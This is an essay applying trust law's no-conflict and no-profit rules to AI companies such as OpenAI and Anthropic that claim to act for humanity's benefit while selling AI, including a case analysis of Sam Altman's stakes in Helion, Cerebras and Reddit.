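# No-conflict and no-profit rules for AI companies that hold control in trust and also sell AI

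## What trustees owe, and in what sense AI companies are trustees

In a trust, one person holds property and must use it for someone else's good. English judges developed the rules of trusts over several centuries, and most common-law countries, including the United States, now have their own versions. Two of the strictest rules concern the trustee's own interests. The no-conflict rule bars trustees from acting where their personal interest, or a duty to someone else, might conflict with their duty under the trust. The no-profit rule bars them from keeping any gain from their position unless the gain is authorized.

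OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe their position in similar terms, saying they develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Both also sell it, and their founders, staff and investors get richer as the companies' value rises. A neutral word for such a company, or for the people who run it, is "steward", meaning someone who controls advanced AI and claims to do so for others' benefit, whether or not the law recognizes a trust. Whether the no-conflict and no-profit rules are relevant to stewards depends on whether, and in what sense, stewards are trustees.

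### A trust for a child

Ruth wants to leave a house and some shares to her granddaughter Mia, who is six. A six-year-old cannot rent out a house or vote shares, so in her will Ruth gives both to her friend Daniel, to hold for Mia until she turns 21. Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and writes its terms. Daniel is the trustee and Mia is the beneficiary. When Ruth dies, Daniel becomes the legal owner. He can sell the house, sign contracts and choose investments, but he cannot treat any of the property as his own.

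Daniel can fail Mia in two ways. He might never open the post, and so leave her money in a company that is visibly failing. That breaches the duty of care, which requires him to manage the property with reasonable skill and attention. Or he might sell the house to himself. That breaches the duty of loyalty, even if he commissioned two valuations and paid the higher, because he was both seller and buyer.

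The no-conflict and no-profit rules are part of a trustee's duty of loyalty, whereas much of the public argument about AI companies is about care, such as whether the engineers tested a model properly or missed something. A company that releases a dangerous model because nobody spotted the flaw has a problem of care. If the directors knew of the flaw and released the model anyway because a delay would have hurt the share price, the problem is one of loyalty, however good the testing was.

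### What makes someone a fiduciary

Trustees are the oldest example of a wider class, fiduciaries, which also includes company directors and many agents. English courts usually quote Lord Justice Millett's description of a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that give rise to trust and confidence, and who owes that person "single-minded loyalty". Daniel is clearly a fiduciary because he accepted the office of trustee. It is harder to decide whether someone is a fiduciary when they were trusted but never took an office.

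The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) dealt with three cases in which customers bought cars on credit arranged by the dealers. The lenders paid the dealers a commission for introducing the customers, who were either not told about it or told only that there might be one. In one case the commission was 25% of the loan and 55% of the total charge for credit. The customers argued that the lenders had paid bribes, or that the dealers were fiduciaries who had taken secret profits. The Court of Appeal agreed with the customers, but the Supreme Court rejected both arguments.

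Under the UK Supreme Court's test, a person becomes a fiduciary by consciously taking on responsibility for another's property or affairs, in circumstances where he or she knows or ought to appreciate that the other expects loyalty. Loyalty here is meant in the strong sense of an attitude of altruism. The test is objective, so a person can be a fiduciary without ever having thought about the duty. Someone who simply starts managing other people's property as if he were their trustee becomes one because, in the words of an older judgment the court quoted, he should not be in a "better position than if he were what he pretends".

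Reliance alone does not create a fiduciary duty. The customers depended on the dealers to some extent and may well have trusted them, but the UK Supreme Court treated trust and vulnerability as consequences of a fiduciary relationship, not as causes of it. It drew on a Canadian decision, *Galambos v Perez*, in which the judges refused to find a fiduciary duty merely because one party had power over another who depended on it. Any sensible onlooker would see that a dealer who promises to look for good finance is still trying to sell a car. The court held that an offer to find the best deal is "not the same as an offer ...".

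One of the customers still recovered the commission, with interest, because a consumer credit statute allows courts to reopen unfair lending relationships. So a seller who owes no loyalty may still owe many other duties. A business can owe loyalty too. Gough Square Chambers' *Fiduciary duties and mortgage brokers post-Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2026) points out that mortgage brokers, who commonly charge the borrower a fee and have no assets of their own to sell, were always more plausible fiduciaries than car dealers.

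A person who pays for a chatbot and relies on it for medical or legal questions has roughly the same relationship to the company as the car buyer in *Hopcraft* had to the dealer. Relying on the chatbot more heavily does not make the company a fiduciary. (*Hopcraft* is English law, and the relevant OpenAI and Anthropic entities are organized under Delaware law, so the ruling is a guide to the idea but does not bind the courts that would hear their cases.) If AI companies are fiduciaries for humanity, it must be because of something they undertook to do.

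### Three things people mean by it

Someone who calls an AI company a trustee may mean that it has a legal duty under a founding document, that it made a public promise, or that its power over other people makes it morally comparable to a trustee. These claims differ greatly in strength and are easy to confuse.

The legal claim fits the OpenAI Foundation best. The Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the AI, and can replace them at any time. Its charitable mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the Foundation's directors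 owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The memorandum lists loyalty and care as separate duties.

Strictly speaking, these people are directors of a charitable corporation, not trustees of a trust. Whether OpenAI's assets are also subject to a charitable trust is disputed. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) refers to a "purported charitable trust" and argues that, even if one existed, the nonprofit's assets had never gone to private purposes. When Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, took the matter to trial, OpenAI's side argued that the money had come without conditions, so that Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", in the words of counsel reported by Michigan Public (2026). The jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury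 rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is the one body here that is literally a trust. Its trustees hold special shares in Anthropic and use them to elect a majority of the company's board, four directors out of seven by the count in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). They owe legal duties, but not to humanity in the way that Daniel owes his to Mia. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped to design the LTBT, describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve a purpose and not for particular beneficiaries. The purpose mirrors the company's own, so it includes combining the pursuit of profit with the mission. Under the trust agreement, the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough can enforce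 the trust. By the reading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This public promise resembles the express undertaking that the dealers in *Hopcraft* never gave, and the justices accepted that a unilateral undertaking can count. Two things weigh against treating it as a fiduciary undertaking. First, a fiduciary in the justices' sense manages the property or affairs of another, while OpenAI's models are its own property. Second, in the next sentence of the Charter, OpenAI undertook only to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders, which would not be enough to discharge Daniel's duty to Mia.

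This promise now rests mainly with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, but publishing it does not make it binding. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, discusses the well-known Charter commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. It explains that this commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate does not include it, and presumably the same goes for the sentence about fiduciary duty.

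A public promise is also easier to reword than a will. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out a newer statement of the company's aims in *Our principles*. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) contrasts the fiduciary language of 2018 with the newer text's wording about society contending with "each successive level of AI capability".

OpenAI Group's directors have a legal duty that looks like a trustee's in one field, safety and security, where they must consider only the mission and may not weigh the stockholders' financial interests. At the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the same person may have to ignore those interests on one agenda item and weigh them on the next.

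Anthropic's board is likewise the board of a PBC, and the company's certificate of incorporation states its mission as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors are certainly fiduciaries, but in the ordinary corporate sense. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes company directors as legally accountable to stockholders by default. The board's commitment to humanity consists of a mission that the law allows it to pursue alongside profit, plus the company's public pledges. In November 2026, when Anthropic was planning its first public sale of shares, experts told the Associated Press that the mechanisms in its filing left it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it was benefiting society (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

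Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Google, which the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) describes as a commercial company ultimately responsible to its shareholders. No charity controls DeepMind. Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding, and it did not commit Google to setting its own interests aside. DeepMind can therefore be compared to a trustee only in a moral sense.

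Roughly, the comparison is that a handful of people make decisions about AI that may reshape the lives of billions, who cannot vote on those decisions or opt out of the results. On this view, anyone with that kind of power over others ought to behave as a trustee would. This fails as a statement of law, because the judges in *Galambos* found that power and dependence are not enough to create such a duty, but it still holds as a moral claim. A court has to ask what the defendant undertook, whereas in a moral argument we can ask what somebody in that position ought to undertake. The moral claim applies to all five bodies, whatever the terms of their legal documents.

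### Can anyone owe a duty to humanity?

One objection is that a duty to humanity is too broad to bind anyone. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) finds it hard to see how such a duty could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all", and compares it with the duty in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, an American case about two partners in a property lease. Salmon took a valuable new lease for himself without telling Meinhard, and the court made him share it. Benjamin Cardozo wrote in the judgment that partners owe each other "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", meaning an exact and uncompromising standard.

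A duty to act for humanity could be hard to enforce because human interests conflict. A cheaper model may help a student and put a translator out of work; an early release may speed up medical research and also help someone who wants to build a weapon. Directors could therefore defend nearly any choice as good for humanity on balance. It is also unclear who could sue if they breached the duty. English courts have long refused to enforce most private trusts that lack identifiable beneficiaries, because nobody could ask the court to make the trustee perform.

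Unlike most other trusts, a charitable trust, such as one for the relief of poverty or the advancement of education, is binding without named beneficiaries because a public official can enforce it. In the United States, that official is usually a state attorney general. Not for Private Gain uses this to argue that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe the public a duty that officials can enforce, while the directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no such duty. Altman's statement to Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors" also supports this argument.

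The events of 2025 partly support this reply. The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) reviewed OpenAI's restructuring with the stated aim of giving the safety mission primacy, "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC". The California Attorney General obtained written commitments that the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, that the state gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to any change in the PBC's mission, and that senior staff will meet state officials regularly. A duty too vague to mean anything would probably not have produced such specific terms. But the terms were negotiated, and no judge has ruled on what the duty requires. Enforcement also depends on officials choosing to act. California had earlier denied Musk relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The reply also applies only to the OpenAI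 Foundation, not to Anthropic's board or DeepMind.

I think *Hopcraft* offers a better answer in a part that isn't about cars. Trustees often have to choose between beneficiaries whose interests conflict. According to the UK Supreme Court, they remain loyal if they choose impartially and without any interest of their own. Suppose Ruth had left her money for the education of children in Leeds. Daniel could spend it in many defensible ways, and nobody could easily prove that he had picked the wrong one. He still could not spend it on a car for himself. A broad purpose makes it very hard to say what a trustee must do, but it does much less to weaken the rule about what he may not take.

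OpenAI's lawyers defended its employees' financial stakes as "all in furtherance of OpenAI's mission", arguing that the company could not otherwise attract and keep the people it needs. They may be right. But if a steward can describe any private gain as a cost of serving humanity, the sceptic's complaint about vagueness applies here too. Daniel had only one person's gains to watch, whereas an AI company has to watch its own revenue, its directors' outside dealings, its founders' and staff's shares, and its investors' returns. Taking the comparison with a trustee seriously means deciding which of these gains are forbidden, and to whom.

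## The rule against conflicts of interest

A beneficiary can show a breach of the no-conflict rule by proving that the trustee's interest and duty might conflict, without proving that the trustee gave in to temptation. Because almost any interest might conflict with a duty, judges needed to limit the rule. English courts usually take the limit from Lord Upjohn's opinion in *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), which requires that a reasonable person looking at the facts of the case would see a "real sensible possibility" of conflict, not just an imaginable one.

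Suppose Daniel wants to sell Mia's house through an estate agency that his wife owns. Any reasonable person would see that he might take a poor offer quickly to earn her the commission. But no reasonable person would worry if his pension fund held a few shares in the bank where he keeps Mia's money.

### Three cases

*Keech v Sandford* (1726) also involved a child, for whom a trustee held a lease on the profits of Romford market, near London. When the lease was about to run out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, because the courts could not hold a child to a promise to pay rent. The trustee then took a new lease in his own name.

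There was clear proof that the landlord had refused to renew the lease for the child, so the child had lost nothing that he could have had. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, still made the trustee hand over the lease and account for the profits since the renewal. He conceded that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal. A trustee who wants the lease himself won't argue very hard with a landlord who refuses to renew it for the beneficiary, and no court can measure how hard he argued.

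*Bray v Ford* (1896) was a libel case. Ford was vice-chairman of the governors of Yorkshire College in Leeds, an unpaid post, and also did the college's legal work for a fee. Bray, another governor, circulated a letter accusing him of profiting improperly from his position. Ford sued, and the jury awarded him £600 after the judge told them that Ford had been entitled to charge. The House of Lords held that the judge was wrong, because a governor could not charge the college without express permission, and ordered a new trial. Lord Herschell called the rule inflexible and based it on the danger, "human nature being what it is", that interest will sway a fiduciary more than duty does. He denied that it rested on morality, so on his view a person can break it without being dishonest.

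In *Hartman v Hartle* (1923), a New Jersey woman had named two sons-in-law as her executors and told them to sell her land and divide the money among her five children. They sold some of it at a public auction for $3,900 to one of her sons, who was secretly bidding for his sister, the wife of one of the executors. About two months later, the sister resold the land for $5,500. The court found no fraud, and an open auction is about as good a test of price as there is. But the court held that neither an executor nor an executor's wife could buy at the sale without a court's prior permission. By then the land belonged to innocent buyers, so the court could not undo the sale. It ordered the wife and the executors to pay the complaining child her one-fifth share of the profit.

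### What counts as a conflict

When Daniel buys Mia's house, his interest conflicts with his duty, because as a buyer he wants a low price and as a trustee he has to seek a high one. A fiduciary's duties can also conflict with each other, even when the fiduciary gains nothing. *Of Punctilios and Paybacks* (Boxx 2002) describes a Kentucky bank that was trustee of two trusts for the same elderly woman. Different people would inherit what remained of each trust. The bank spent the capital of one trust on her nursing home, and the heirs to that trust sued. The court held that the bank had failed in its duty of "utmost fidelity" to both sets of heirs.

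Overlapping interests are a different case. If Daniel and the trust own shares in the same company, both gain when the price rises, and he has no reason to neglect Mia. A conflict arises if their interests diverge, for example if the company offers to buy back a limited number of shares at a generous price and Daniel has to decide whose shares to offer.

If an AI company needs electricity and its chief executive owns part of a power company, both have an interest in the power company's success. People who defend executives' outside investments often have this kind of overlap in mind. But the overlap doesn't extend to the price of the electricity, or to whether another supplier would be better.

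American courts apply a limit similar to Lord Upjohn's. In *Fulton National Bank v. Tate*, one of the cases Boxx discusses, an executor named Tate wanted to swap land of his own with a marble company. The company also leased land from the estate he was managing and badly needed to renew its leases. It refused to complete the swap until the estate renewed them, and the parties signed both deals on the same day. Tate had not sold anything to the estate or bought anything from it. The judges accepted that "merely vague or remote possible selfish advantages" are not enough to bring a trustee's conduct into question. But Tate's advantage was neither vague nor remote, so he had to prove he had made no profit on the swap or hand the profit over, whether or not the estate had got worse terms.

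### The rule as a statute

The Uniform Trust Code is a model law that most American states have adopted, with local changes. The West Virginia Legislature's *Duty of loyalty* is one state's version of section 802, which sets out that duty. It starts with the general rule that a trustee must run the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries", which is why lawyers call the strict version of loyalty the sole-interest rule.

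Next come the voidable transactions. A sale or other deal involving trust property is voidable if the trustee makes it for his or her own account, or if a conflict between duty and personal interest otherwise affects it. "Voidable" means that the deal stands until a beneficiary asks a court to undo it, so Mia could keep a bargain that turned out well for her and cancel one that didn't. The trustee has five possible defences:

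- the terms of the trust authorized the deal;
- a court approved it;
- the beneficiary sued too late;
- the beneficiary consented to it, ratified it later or released the trustee;
- the trustee made the contract before becoming a trustee or thinking of becoming one.

A fair price is not on the list. Neither is leaving the room while a co-trustee decides.

Section 802 also covers transactions with people and businesses close to the trustee. The law presumes a conflict if the trustee deals with a spouse, with children, siblings, parents or their spouses, or with the trustee's own agent or lawyer. It also presumes one if the trustee deals with a business in which the trustee has an interest that "might affect the trustee's best judgment". Unlike a trustee who buys for his or her own account, a trustee in these cases can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the connection did not affect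 the transaction.

The rule also covers some conduct that does not involve trust property. A trustee who takes an opportunity that properly belonged to the trust has a conflict. If a trustee does private business with a beneficiary and gets more than a normal commercial advantage, the beneficiary can cancel the deal unless the trustee proves it was fair.

Trustees may enter into a short list of ordinary dealings as long as they are fair. They may agree with a beneficiary on their appointment and pay, take reasonable compensation, and advance their own money to protect the trust. They may also arrange a transaction between two trusts they manage, and a bank that acts as trustee may deposit the trust's cash with itself. A separate exception covers trustees who invest trust money in funds that also pay them for services. Boxx sees such exceptions as minor, for cases where "convenience far outweighs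 risk".

Finally, if a proposed deal might break the rule, the court can appoint a special fiduciary to decide on it. This is the closest that section 802 comes to recusal, the practice of stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest. But the court picks the substitute, not the conflicted trustee or the trustee's colleagues.

### No further inquiry

When a trustee deals with the trust for personal benefit, American courts apply the "no further inquiry" rule, under which they do not consider whether the price was fair or the trustee meant well. According to Boxx, the rule also covers transactions that substantially affect the trustee's personal interests, but a trustee with a less substantial conflict can defend the transaction by proving that it was fair.

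One of Boxx's examples is a Tennessee undertaker, Blackwell, whom a court had put in joint charge of an elderly woman's affairs. He and his colleague moved her prepaid burial policy to his own funeral home. Her funeral was the most expensive that Blackwell had ever provided, and it cost over $18,000 more than the policy paid out. Although she needed a funeral and the colleague had made all the decisions about it, the appeal court allowed Blackwell only his actual expenses and no profit.

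Under this rule, courts can cancel deals that may have been perfectly fair. Boxx describes the trustee's duty as "not the duty to resist temptation but to eliminate temptation". The argument for such a strict duty is that temptation is strong and people give in to it without noticing, while the trustee controls the evidence and the beneficiaries cannot watch what the trustee does. A court that tries to judge fairness afterwards will therefore often get it wrong, usually in the trustee's favour. If all this is true, it is better to lose some good deals than to let through bad ones that nobody can detect. The judges in *Fulton* accepted that the rule is meant to deter trustees, not to compensate beneficiaries.

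How well the argument carries over to an AI developer depends on the premise.

The temptation is large at OpenAI, where the chief executive, Sam Altman, holds no direct equity but has invested in companies that have done business with it. A document that Elon Musk's lawyer showed in court in May 2026 listed nine such companies. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), his holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. They included $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-aging drugs. Forbes put his whole fortune at about $4 billion, so more than half of it seems to have been in companies that deal with OpenAI. Having no equity in OpenAI may make the conflict worse, because Altman gains when a supplier he partly owns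 charges OpenAI a high price, but doesn't directly bear any of OpenAI's loss. Whether interests of this size change people's judgment is an empirical question that researchers have studied.

Judges worry about a trustee's control of the evidence, and a Missouri case in CALI's *Duty of Loyalty*, a casebook chapter for law students, shows why. Snyder, who had spent about forty years in the grocery business, sold one of his stores to a friend's family trust. He assured the friend that a Wal-Mart opening nearby would do little lasting harm to sales, and that the friend's son was ready to run the store. The family knew nothing about groceries and had to rely on what he told them. Snyder became trustee on 30 May 1995, signed the sale for both sides the next day, and later argued that the family had consented. The court held that the consent was no defence, because the family had not known what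 he knew.

OpenAI's directors seem to have had a similar problem. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that the board that dismissed him in 2023 was troubled by how little it knew about his personal investments. The later board created an audit committee to review such conflicts, but according to the letter, OpenAI had not disclosed any details. The public learned the value of Altman's investments as a result of Musk's lawsuit.

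The premise about watching is weaker. Mia cannot read accounts and has nobody to read them for her. Humanity can't supervise OpenAI either, but state attorneys general, Congress and reporters can ask questions on its behalf. A stock-market listing would add to this scrutiny. When OpenAI filed confidentially for one in 2026, Chang expected closer scrutiny of deals between the company and its insiders (*OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, 2026). But all this attention came late. Altman first raised Helion with the board in 2022, and the list of holdings did not appear until 2026.

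Whether a court can judge a deal's fairness afterwards depends on what the company is buying. Many firms sell computing capacity, so an expert could compare prices. But nobody has yet sold commercial electricity from a fusion plant, so if OpenAI bought a future share of it, a court would have very little to help it judge whether the price was too high.

The judges in *Fulton* also recognized that if the rules are too dangerous for trustees, responsible people will refuse the job. This is a serious worry in AI, where people who understand the business well enough to oversee it have often invested in it.

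### Helion

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, the year he became chairman of its board, and put in another $375 million in 2021. By the time of the trial he owned about a third of it, according to GeekWire. He testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power in the future, and a second in March 2026. Altman said he knew of the second agreement but not its details. OpenAI has not yet received any power from Helion.

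The 2026 talks were much larger in scale. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI might initially secure 12.5% of Helion's output, which would amount to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. The House Oversight Committee cites reporting that Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. Investors had valued the company at $5.4 billion in January 2025. At the proposed valuation, a third of Helion would be worth more than $11 billion on paper.

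Altman answers that he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement. He told the court that, in practice, his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out much of his involvement. He had suggested and recommended the partner, and he acknowledged that he spent a huge percentage of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. The people who took over the decision also knew whose company it was. According to the reporting in the House letter, some employees avoided the Slack channel about the proposed investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

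Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. He no longer owed Helion loyalty as a director, so his duties to the two companies no longer conflicted. His financial interest in Helion still conflicted with his duty to OpenAI, as he acknowledged in a post quoted by Business Today (2026): "I will have a financial interest in Helion, so still be recused from negotiations".

If Altman were a trustee and OpenAI's money were trust property, the strict rule would easily settle this case. Nobody could say that a one-third stake in Helion worth $1.7 billion was too remote to affect his judgment. The beneficiaries could cancel both agreements, and any investment OpenAI made in Helion, without showing that the terms were bad. OpenAI's need for electricity would not be a defence, just as the old woman's need for a funeral was not a defence in Blackwell's case. Before OpenAI could safely deal with Helion,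 Altman would have to sell his stake, or OpenAI would need permission from a court or someone else entitled to give it.

### Cerebras

Cerebras makes chips for running AI models. Reuters described its agreement with OpenAI as a $10 billion deal, but Cerebras valued it at more than $20 billion in the prospectus for its May 2026 stock-market listing. Under the contract, signed in December 2025, OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, with an option on more. It also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares for practically nothing. About 4.5 million of these shares became available with the loan. Another 5.6 million depend on Cerebras reaching a market value of $40 billion or on certain payments from OpenAI. The rest depend on deliveries of capacity, and OpenAI gets all 33.4 million only if it buys 2 gigawatts.

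At the offering price of $185 a share, the full warrant would be worth about $6.2 billion. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that OpenAI's windfall could eventually top $5 billion. So the deal may well have been excellent for OpenAI.

Altman's own stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his estimated fortune. A court might call an interest of that size remote, as the judges in *Fulton* allowed, and a reasonable person might not see a real possibility that it would sway him. But *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page by critics of the company, also lists Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Adam D'Angelo, a director, as Cerebras shareholders. Under the strict rule, a court would have to examine each person who took part in the decision, and one substantial stake would be enough.

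The contract probably made those stakes more valuable. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) notes that the contract could be far larger than Cerebras's revenue, which was about $510 million in 2025. Cerebras sold shares to investors for about $36 each in September 2025, $89 in January 2026 and $185 in May. Demand for AI chips was rising anyway, so not all of the increase came from OpenAI's order.

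If a court found a substantial conflict, the beneficiaries could cancel the contract despite OpenAI's excellent terms, or they could keep it, along with the chips and the warrant. The strict rule would put future contracts at risk, because a supplier will hesitate to build data centers for a customer that can cancel whenever the market price falls.

### Sierra and the smaller holdings

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He also co-founded and runs Sierra, which builds AI agents for businesses. When Sierra launched, Fortune (2024) reported that it built partly on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card* describes Sierra as one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". In Robison (2024), *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*, Taylor promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap". He told Fortune that he saw no inherent conflict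 because his job at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations. The year before, the investor Reid Hoffman had left the same board to avoid the appearance of conflicts with his other AI companies.

Taylor owes loyalty to both Sierra and OpenAI, and as a founder of Sierra he presumably has a large personal stake in it. A trust court would presume a conflict in any contract between the two companies, and Taylor would find that presumption hard to rebut. The partnership would therefore be voidable.

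Cancelling contracts would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's board might discuss whether to sell its own customer-service agents, or how much to charge companies that build on its models. Either decision could greatly help or seriously harm Sierra, but neither is a transaction with Sierra that a court could set aside. Taylor's description of the job makes the conflict harder to avoid, because governance includes deciding questions like these. A chair who took the promise literally would have to miss much of the board's discussion of strategy. Under the strict rule, Taylor could not hold both positions without permission.

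Altman's former stake in Reddit shows the limits of recusal in another way. Reuters reports that the stake was worth over $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024. In May of that year, OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Altman took part in the negotiations. He testified that the board would approve any final terms, that he had other people in the room, and that this was a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He also said the deal came out of a mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context.

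That explanation is reasonable. The person with the conflict is often the one who knows the most, so the strict rule can lead to a worse deal by keeping him out. But it is hard to say that someone has recused himself from a deal he negotiates. A trust court would treat the Reddit deal as voidable. It would probably do the same with any substantial contract with Stripe or Retro, where Altman's stakes were worth hundreds of millions. For the remaining companies on the list, including Lattice, which makes personnel software, and Humane, which made AI devices, the answer would depend, as with Cerebras, on whether his stake was large enough to matter.

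### The inquiries

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 to find out whether executives were using money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies they had invested in. It asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, both by 22 May. The committee said it wanted to inform possible legislation, so it was not trying to cancel any of the deals.

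Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to examine OpenAI's documents before its expected listing. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions", according to Reuters. The SEC declined to comment. One of their concerns was that state pension funds and small investors would automatically own OpenAI shares through index funds, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* explains. This concern is about future shareholders, who are not the people OpenAI's charitable mission is meant to serve.

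Musk's lawsuit might have led to a ruling on at least some of these dealings, since his claims included breach of charitable trust. But the judge adopted the jury's verdict that Musk had sued too late and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. No court has decided whether any of the deals was improper.

### Why corporate law lets these deals stand

Courts once held company directors to much the same standard as trustees. In *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie* (1854), the House of Lords released a railway company from a contract to buy iron fittings because its chairman was also a partner in the firm that sold them. The judges refused to consider whether the price was fair. Company law in both Britain and the United States has since moved far from this strict approach.

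OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state loosened further in 2025, a deal in which a director or officer has an interest is generally safe if disinterested directors or disinterested stockholders approve it. The directors must act in good faith and know the material facts, and the stockholders' vote must be informed. Without either approval, the company can still protect the deal by showing that it was fair. If most of the board has an interest, approval by directors requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

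The three steps OpenAI points to (disclosure, recusal and board approval) therefore help a fiduciary under Delaware law, but they would not have helped the executors in *Hartman*.

The Foundation's charitable status doesn't make the trust rule apply. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a charity organized as a corporation is subject to the corporate rules on conflicts, not the stricter ones for trustees. Its directors still have to pursue the charitable purpose, but a conflicted deal is not voidable merely because of the conflict.

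There are reasonable arguments for treating directors less strictly than trustees. The trust scholar Austin Scott, whom Boxx quotes, thought that the duty should be stricter the more independent authority a fiduciary has. A trustee like Daniel can often act alone, while a director can act only as one member of a board. Companies also choose directors partly for their connections, and a ban on dealing with connected firms would deprive companies of good contracts. The main alternative to a ban is to review such deals for fairness.

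Scott's point assumes that the other directors are independent enough to stop a colleague, which is open to question at OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that Brockman held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If D'Angelo does own Cerebras shares, he may not have counted as disinterested when that contract came up. *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors as also sitting on OpenAI Group's board in late 2026, so the parent charity had few directors who could review the Group board's decisions as outsiders.

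Under Delaware law, much depends on who approved each contract, what they knew about their colleagues' holdings, and what they owned themselves. OpenAI has not published these facts, and the House committee is seeking them by requesting the audit committee's records. But these facts would not matter for a trustee with a stake like Altman's in Helion.

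## The rule against unauthorized profit

Mia can cancel a conflicted deal between Daniel and the trust, but she has no power to cancel a deal he makes with a stranger, even if he profits from it. Suppose that while looking after her shares, he learns the company owns land worth far more than investors realize, and he buys some shares for himself. Mia still has all her shares, and his buying may even raise their price. Under the no-profit rule, he owes her everything he makes on his own shares, unless he had informed consent.

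The usual remedy is an account of profits, a court order to hand over the gain whether or not the beneficiary lost anything. Neither honesty nor having benefited the beneficiary is a defence. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the leading modern English case, the UK Supreme Court reaffirmed two older decisions against people who had made money for those they served.

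### Regal and Boardman

In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942), a company that owned a cinema wanted to lease two more through a new subsidiary. The landlord insisted that either the directors guarantee the rent personally or the subsidiary have £5,000 of paid-up capital. The directors would not give guarantees, and they concluded that Regal could find only £2,000. So Regal bought 2,000 of the subsidiary's £1 shares, the directors bought another 2,000 with their own money, the company's solicitor bought 500, and some outsiders bought the remaining 500 between them. The shareholders later sold at a profit of £2 16s 1d per share, or about £5,600 for the directors.

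Regal, by then under new owners, sued its former directors for that profit. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the directors had acted in good faith and the company could not have made the investment without them. The House of Lords reversed. Lord Russell said that liability arises from "the mere fact of a profit" made through the office. It did not matter whether Regal could have bought the shares itself, or whether the directors had helped or harmed it. The result was odd, because the money went to Regal, whose new owners had just agreed to the sale price and now, in effect, got some of it back. The directors could easily have protected themselves by asking Regal's shareholders to approve the purchase, since they seem to have held most of the shares themselves.

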